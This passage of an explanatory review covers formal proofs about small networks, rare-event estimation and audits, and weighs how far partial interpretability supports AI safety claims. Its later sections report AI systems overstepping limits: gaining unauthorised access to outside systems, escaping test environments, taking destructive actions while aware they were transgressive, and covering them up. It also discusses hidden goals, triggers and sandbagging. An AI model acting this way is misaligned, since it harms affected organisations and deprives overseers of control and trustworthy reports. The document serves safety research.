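Exhaustive checking covers every input but doesn't explain how the model works, and it soon requires too much computation. By Gross and colleagues' formulas, increasing the input from four numbers to ten would multiply the computation needed to check every input by about 170 billion, while the computation for the second kind of proof would rise about sixfold.

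### Why shorter proofs prove less

A shorter proof saves work by not computing some parts of the model exactly. To keep the bound valid, the researchers have to assume that each of those parts does as much harm as it could, even if those worst cases could never all happen together.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two parts of a network add their outputs, and both depend on the same input, which is 0 or 1. At 0 they output −2 and 3, and at 1 they output 3 and −2, so the total is always 1. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −2 − 2 = −4, which would require the input to be 0 and 1 at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before taking worst cases. This change accounts for the difference between 34.9 and 70.2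 percent in the table.

Small unexplained residues cause the same trouble when there are many of them. Suppose the known mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 10 logits, and 12 residues can each raise or lower that lead by 1. In the worst case they lower it by 12, so the proof fails. If each residue independently had an even chance of raising or lowering the lead, the lead would disappear only when at least 11 of the 12 lowered it, which has a probability of 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3 percent.

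Errors can also grow as they pass through the network. Suppose an error of length 0.1 passes through three matrices, each of which doubles most vectors but stretches vectors in one particular direction tenfold. A typical error grows to 0.8, while the worst-case bound, which assumes a tenfold stretch each time, is 100. The true maximum may be far lower, because an error that one matrix stretches tenfold may then point in a direction that the next matrix only doubles. Multiplying the matrices together would show whether it is, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established almost nothing.

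A weak bound can therefore come from the mathematics of the proof rather than from a poor explanation. In one comparison, two proofs simplified the same small part of the model and differed only in how they bounded the resulting error. One proved an accuracy of 63 percent and the other about 0.0003 percent. But the explanation also matters. Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers.

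### Proofs as tests of earlier explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to test competing explanations of the same kind of network. The network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and outputs the result of combining them. According to one published explanation, each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements alike. This is true, but it leaves open how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights and turned both explanations into proofs. For their own explanation, the proof has four steps:

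1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has in the idealised network. The new explanation makes this network so symmetrical that one run is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pair as proved if the lead is larger than this difference.

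They tried this on 100 networks, all of which answer every one of the 14,400 pairs correctly. The older explanation gave a bound of 0 percent every time. The new one gave a bound close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and 0 for the rest, with an average of 50.4 percent. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many actually departed from the explanation. Some lacked neurons for combinations that the explanation requires, and in others a quantity that should have been constant varied between neurons. The 55 percent of networks with neither defect had an average bound of 91.7 percent.

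A tight proof is much stronger evidence for an explanation than experiments that intervene on a network's activity. Wu and colleagues repeated interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the older explanation, this time on a network where it could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when translating the explanation into mathematics.

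In another standard example, addition modulo 59, earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the network's perceptron but not how it computes one from the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that it approximates an integral. For inputs *a* and *b*, a possible answer *c* and a frequency *k*, the integral is

∫ relu(cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)) cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

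with *φ* running from −π to π. The result is largest when *c* is the right answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the approximation, as in a school exercise on the area under a curve.

From this, Yip and colleagues proved a bound on the error for all inputs without running the network on each one. The bound on relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 depending on the frequency, while the actual average error was 0.03 to 0.05. The bound is loose mainly because the proof assumes the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and can't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles cancelling out. Still, any bound below 1 shows that the explanation captures part of the computation.

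Even this explanation was incomplete at first. The formula for the algorithm these networks were thought to use explained 86 percent of the variance in the logits, while a rival formula explained 98 percent. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker signals at twice each main frequency, which help the network on inputs where the main signal nearly vanishes.

### Guarantees over a region

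There are too many possible images to test a network on each one. Researchers can instead choose a region of inputs and use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over the whole region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a verifier to compare a circuit with the full network. Its region contains every image that differs from one of three sample images by at most a fixed amount at each pixel. The verifier gives the circuit and the full network the same input and checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance anywhere in the region.

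The researchers compared circuits they had tested only on the sample images with circuits the verifier had approved at every step of the search. The table shows how many of the sample-tested circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, and the average number of neurons or filters (small pattern detectors) in each kind.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Sample-tested circuits that held | Size, sample-tested | Size, verified | Full network |
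|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 31 |
| Everyday objects | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 72 |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 48 |
| Runways | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 8 |

All the verified circuits held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger than the sample-tested ones. Finding a verified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for a sample-tested one. Verification can also cover every value the removed parts take in the region. Under that test, all the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance, compared with only 33 to 63 percent of circuits found with zero or mean ablation.

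These regions are tiny, and enlarging them makes the circuits less useful as explanations. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sample-tested circuits held, and the verified ones contained an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. A circuit that large matches the network almost everywhere but hardly simplifies it. The tolerance is also generous. For digits, the circuit's logit for the right class could differ from the network's by up to 2, which doesn't guarantee that both choose the same class. The researchers also tested a criterion that does guarantee this.

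Other guarantees concern the input rather than the network's components. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of input features, such as pixels, that, when held fixed, keep the network's answer the same however the other features vary within a given distance of the original input. Such an explanation resembles an anchor but is proved rather than estimated by sampling. It covers only inputs near the original and doesn't describe the network's internal computation.

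### Whether the obstacle is cost or principle

The traffic-sign network, the largest in the circuit experiments, has about 273,000 parameters, and the modular-addition network has about 200,000. GPT-2 small has 124 million and is tiny by current standards.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find a circuit below a given size that gives the same output as a multilayer perceptron. For one input, the problem is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. For all inputs, the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is believed to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because it requires ruling out a mismatch on every input. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when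 the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

These results are about the worst possible networks, and Adolfi and colleagues say the results should not discourage people from interpreting real ones. Training might produce networks with a helpful structure, though the researchers think the evidence so far is against this. People can also settle for a circuit with at least one component that it can't do without, even if others are superfluous. An efficient algorithm can find such a circuit for a single input, but it is an open question whether this is possible for all inputs.

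The difficulty also depends on the network's architecture. If each input feature has its own small subnetwork and the model adds their outputs, a verifier can find the smallest sufficient explanation, and the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues proved that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks once subnetworks can combine even a small, fixed number of features. They made it manageable by computing each subnetwork's worst case separately. This is the shortcut that gave −4 instead of 1 in their example, so it may reject an explanation that is sufficient. The explanations it found were still significantly smaller than those from standard methods.

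Explaining a model's answers on many inputs at once is sometimes easier than explaining its answer on one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, looked for sets of features that preserve a model's answers with a given probability, averaged over a fixed dataset. They proved that an efficient algorithm can find such a set from which no feature can be removed, even for a neural network, while the corresponding problem for a single prediction is NP-hard. But this guarantee covers only the dataset. Bassan and colleagues note that a set that determines the answer on every possible input often has to include nearly all the features.

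Proofs about larger models are still possible in principle. A model with a limited input length has finitely many text inputs, so checking all of them would settle any question about its outputs, but there are too many prompts of even twenty tokens to check. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes the limit to the computation required and says its method should reach larger networks as verifiers improve.

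Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, a large model could be reliable on every input even though no short proof of this exists, and better verifiers would help only by reducing the computation that long proofs need. A model that works by a bag of heuristics might also have little regularity for a short proof to use. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with arguments about how errors typically combine. In the example with 12 residues, such an argument would give a risk of about 0.3 percent if the residues are independent, but an unusual input could violate that assumption.

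## What partial understanding supports in a safety claim

Nobody has a proof that covers every input to a commercial language model, so anyone who argues that such a model is safe has to rely on tests and explanations that cover only some inputs. How much support these provide depends on the safety claim.

### Three kinds of claim

Researchers can show that a mechanism exists with a single well-tested case. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step, and the graph may have missed other contributions, but neither undermines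 the claim that the step exists. Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues insight on only about a quarter of prompts, but that hardly matters for their case studies, which they call "existence proofs".

A claim that a mechanism explains typical behaviour requires the mechanism to account for a high proportion of inputs from a stated distribution. The claim can still hold despite some failures. For example, the account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name holds even though the model picks the wrong one on 1 percent of prompts.

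A claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism applies to every input. If an explanation matches the model on 99.9 percent of inputs, a mechanism that operates only on the remaining 0.1 percent could do anything without contradicting the explanation. Finding harmless mechanisms, however many, doesn't establish the claim, but a single confirmed dangerous one refutes it, so partial understanding is much more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe.

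### What it is worth to find nothing

Still, a careful search that finds nothing is some evidence of safety. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and let *d* be the probability that the search would reveal such a mechanism if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of danger after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

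If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a method that reveals a problem 25 percent of the time exposes 25 of the 100. Of the 975 models that pass, 75 (7.7 percent) are dangerous. The table gives the result for other detection rates, again assuming that 10 percent of the models are dangerous.

| Detection rate | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
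| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the starting probability or the detection rate for a real model. False alarms make a clean result even weaker evidence. If the method with the 25 percent detection rate also flagged 20 percent of harmless models, a clean result would lower the probability only from 10 to 9.4 percent.

An explanation's coverage can be used as the detection rate only if danger is spread evenly over the inputs. Suppose an explanation covers 95 percent of inputs, but nine out of ten dangerous mechanisms operate only on the other 5 percent. The detection rate is then at most 10 percent, and a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10 percent to 9.1 percent at best. With a 95 percent detection rate, it would fall to 0.6 percent. There is some reason to expect this kind of concentration, because developers are likely to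 notice bad behaviour on common inputs and train it away. What remains will tend to involve the rare, unfamiliar or adversarial inputs that explanations also cover worst.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their own method found no problems, this would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there was a significant chance that they had missed the problem. They thought they might still "get lucky" and catch some. In ZURB's *You can see inside the model now*, Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the same point about audits, saying that something that doesn't show up may still be there and that an auditor wants more of a guarantee.

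### Tests that find no failures

Developers can also test a model's behaviour directly, without explaining it. If a model fails on a share *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *n* = 3,000 and *q* = 0.1 percent, this is about 5 percent. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, developers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3/*n*.

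Passing 3,000 tests without a failure is reassuring for many purposes, but a widely used model may answer a billion requests. If it fails once in a million requests, it will fail about a thousand times, yet there is a 99.7 percent chance that 3,000 tests would find no failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

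Real incidents show how much a failure rate depends on which inputs one counts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

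Anthropic found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts where it believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed the fourth because its search had overlooked a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The rate was about one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the second. The second rate would understate the risk of running another misconfigured evaluation, because nearly all of those transcripts came from situations where such an incident was much less likely.

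The larger search also had limited coverage. Its first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. Claude did not review the other 98 percent. This filter is sensible for finding intrusions over the internet, but the result provides little evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no such signs.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

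Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate how often a model produces a given kind of output, even when that output is too rare to appear in any random sample of practical size. They call this problem low-probability estimation. It requires precise definitions of both the input distribution and the kind of output.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction on a given kind of input, such as random fragments of Python code that end in a colon. Each model was run on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds to establish the true frequencies. The tokens chosen had frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

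One approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails whenever its input contains a word that appears in one input in a million. Researchers could sample from an altered distribution in which half of the inputs contain the word, and weight each failure by the input's original probability divided by its new one, which is 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. About half of the samples fail, so the average over all samples is about one in a million, the true failure rate. The hard part is finding which inputs to make more common. Wu and Hilton used gradients to identify tokens that push the model towards the target output.

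The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require a single failing input. Suppose an output occurs when two quantities inside the model add up to more than 10. In 1,000 samples, the first quantity is 6 once, the second is 6 on a different sample, and all other values are below 4, so no sample's total reaches 10. But if researchers combine every first quantity with every second one, they get a million artificial cases, one of which exceeds 10, so they estimate a frequency of one in a million. The estimate is reasonable if the two quantities vary independently, but can be badly wrong if they don't. Wu and Hilton's main version of this method splits the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them in the same way, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion.

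Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches did better than random sampling. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that uses a cryptographic hash to scramble its input into a code. We can estimate the probability of a particular code by treating the codes as random, but finding an input that produces it is infeasible, and a hidden trigger could be just as hard to find.

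When importance sampling finds no failing input, it returns an estimate of zero, which a safety auditor could mistake for evidence that the model is safe. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the method often returns zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't know those probabilities.

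Parulekar and Liu instead approach the rare event in stages. They keep the activations that come closest to producing the output, generate new ones near them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer that bias.

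These methods might improve safety by detecting a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. This goal is still distant. Their experiments used single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, whereas a dangerous plan would involve long outputs in realistic situations. A very broad distribution might also give a specific trigger a probability far below one in a billion, the lowest frequency in either study.

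### Audits with planted flaws

Researchers can estimate the detection rate in the calculation above by planting flaws in models and counting how many of them auditors find.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise in which a red team gave a model a flaw and several blue teams tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of research summaries, praises an audit from March 2025 in which teams had different levels of access to the model. Because the teams worked blind, researchers couldn't pick methods they already knew would succeed.

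A few successes don't establish a high detection rate. If auditors found the planted flaw in 20 out of 20 independent exercises, the true rate could still be as low as 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To support a claim of 95 percent detection at the same confidence, they would need 59 successes in a row. The result would also apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and to teams who knew there was something to find.

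Flaws that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to see. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their biases. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, although the researchers had expected them to be active only where the biases were relevant. A researcher could therefore have seen them on almost any prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect whatever is permanently linked to the assistant's character. This method is promising for goals that affect everything a model does, but it would miss a goal that becomes active only on a rare trigger.

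### System cards and risk reports

Anthropic has used interpretability in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it carried them out. An online overview of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview lists similar behaviour in preliminary versions, including escapes from isolated test environments and deliberate cover-ups. Training greatly reduced this behaviour, but an analysis of the model's internals found that positive emotions made it act more impulsively.

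In both cases, testers had observed bad behaviour and interpretability helped to explain it. Both findings are claims that something exists, so low coverage does little to weaken them. The finding about awareness makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation, but it depends on the internal signal meaning the same thing during a reckless action as it did in the examples researchers used to identify it.

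Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further and argues that certain dangers are absent or small. It separates "pervasive" misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour in general, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic judges that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, how it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment.

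For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic argues instead that the *expected harm* is low, partly because safeguards would limit the damage. It acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Treating the two kinds of misalignment separately is reasonable, because pervasive misalignment has many chances to appear on the inputs that people examine, while context-dependent misalignment may appear only on inputs that nobody has examined.

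The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* paraphrases part of Anthropic's argument as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". Anthropic assumes that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave in secret, so it treats the lack of observed misbehaviour as a sign that the risk is low. The inference holds as far as the assumption does, because the assumption amounts to a high *d*. The post also notes that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is inherently hard to detect, so *d* should be lower for sandbagging.

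Outsiders have had limited means of checking these judgements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, assessed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR kept all its conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the reasoning but can't discover a mechanism that Anthropic missed.

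In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So a few events in an unusual setting changed the overall judgement, although hundreds of millions of other transcripts contained nothing comparable.

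### Whether interpretability can provide assurance

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of using interpretability to assure safety. He argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence about deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He wants a "brain scan" that would be very likely to identify a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

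Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The features might therefore cover about 3 percent of the concepts. Detecting most problems also would not guarantee safety. If "most" meant 90 percent, a clean scan would reduce a 10 percent risk to 1.1 percent. That would be a great improvement on the methods of 2025, but it may not be enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

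Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to share this hope. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that people who reject behavioural tests as unreliable rarely hold interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent confident conclusions even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. He expects neither approach to become highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people without a breakthrough, perhaps one made with the help of AI researchers. He therefore recommends combining several imperfect defences, including interpretability. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

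The value of an extra layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose two methods each detect 70 percent of dangerous mechanisms. If they fail independently, both miss only 9 percent, and two clean results reduce a 10 percent risk to 1 percent. If they miss the same mechanisms, the second adds nothing, and the risk stays at the 3.2 percent left after the first clean result. Nanda hopes that interpretability will supply a less correlated signal. That is plausible when interpretability is combined with tests of behaviour, but less so when two interpretability methods are combined. In the experiments with quirky models, for instance, a detector based on SAE features mostly failed on the same tasks as one based on plain activations.

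Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, summarises Nanda's view as being that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. If a dangerous plan uses one concept, the chance of catching it on a single occasion is then 81 percent. Repeated monitoring raises that chance towards 90 percent but no further, because a tenth of the concepts are never detected. Nanda said in the same interview that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but that he doesn't expect anything else to do so either.

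Commenters on Nanda's post discussed whether researchers who understood 99.9 percent of a model could protect against deception by running only that part. Any deceptive circuit in the rest would be left out. One reply was that the explanation might carry hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of its features. Another was that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models that they address. Even the replacement models used to build attribution graphs often differ from the original model in their top prediction.

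Another comment on the post favours interpretability. Companies train their chatbots to sound friendly and harmless more intensively than researchers train the flawed models they build for experiments. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work better in an experiment than on a commercial product, whose internal activity might indicate its goals more accurately than its answers do. This is a good reason not to judge interpretability and questioning only by how well they detect planted flaws.

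By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he argues for work that researchers can check on measurable tasks related to safety. His example is Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model could detect that it was being tested. In that study, a simple change to the activations worked better than complex methods.

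AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects the aim more completely. The essay compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and compressing them into a paragraph would probably lose the unusual cases that the model needed its complexity to handle, which are often where the risks lie. The essay recommends a top-down approach called representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the mechanism behind them.

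The essay's best argument is about compression, and the circuits that reproduce a model's correct answers but not its errors are a clear example. The success of simple linear probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks also supports the essay's preference for top-down methods. But the compression argument is mainly an objection to explaining a whole model, and it is a weak objection to showing that a particular mechanism exists. Calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" is also too harsh, given that blue teams had used interpretability to help find a planted flaw. Representation engineering also has the problem of coverage, because researchers have to identify its patterns on some set of inputs.

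Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts, but they accept many of the negative results, including a large comparison in which prompting and fine-tuning were both better than SAE features at making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. For auditors who don't know what to look for, they propose using SAEs to list concepts that bias a model's outputs or that it relies on by mistake, which people can then test by other means. The dictionary can be less complete for this purpose than for assurance, because a partial list still helps an auditor but is weak evidence that there is nothing else to find.
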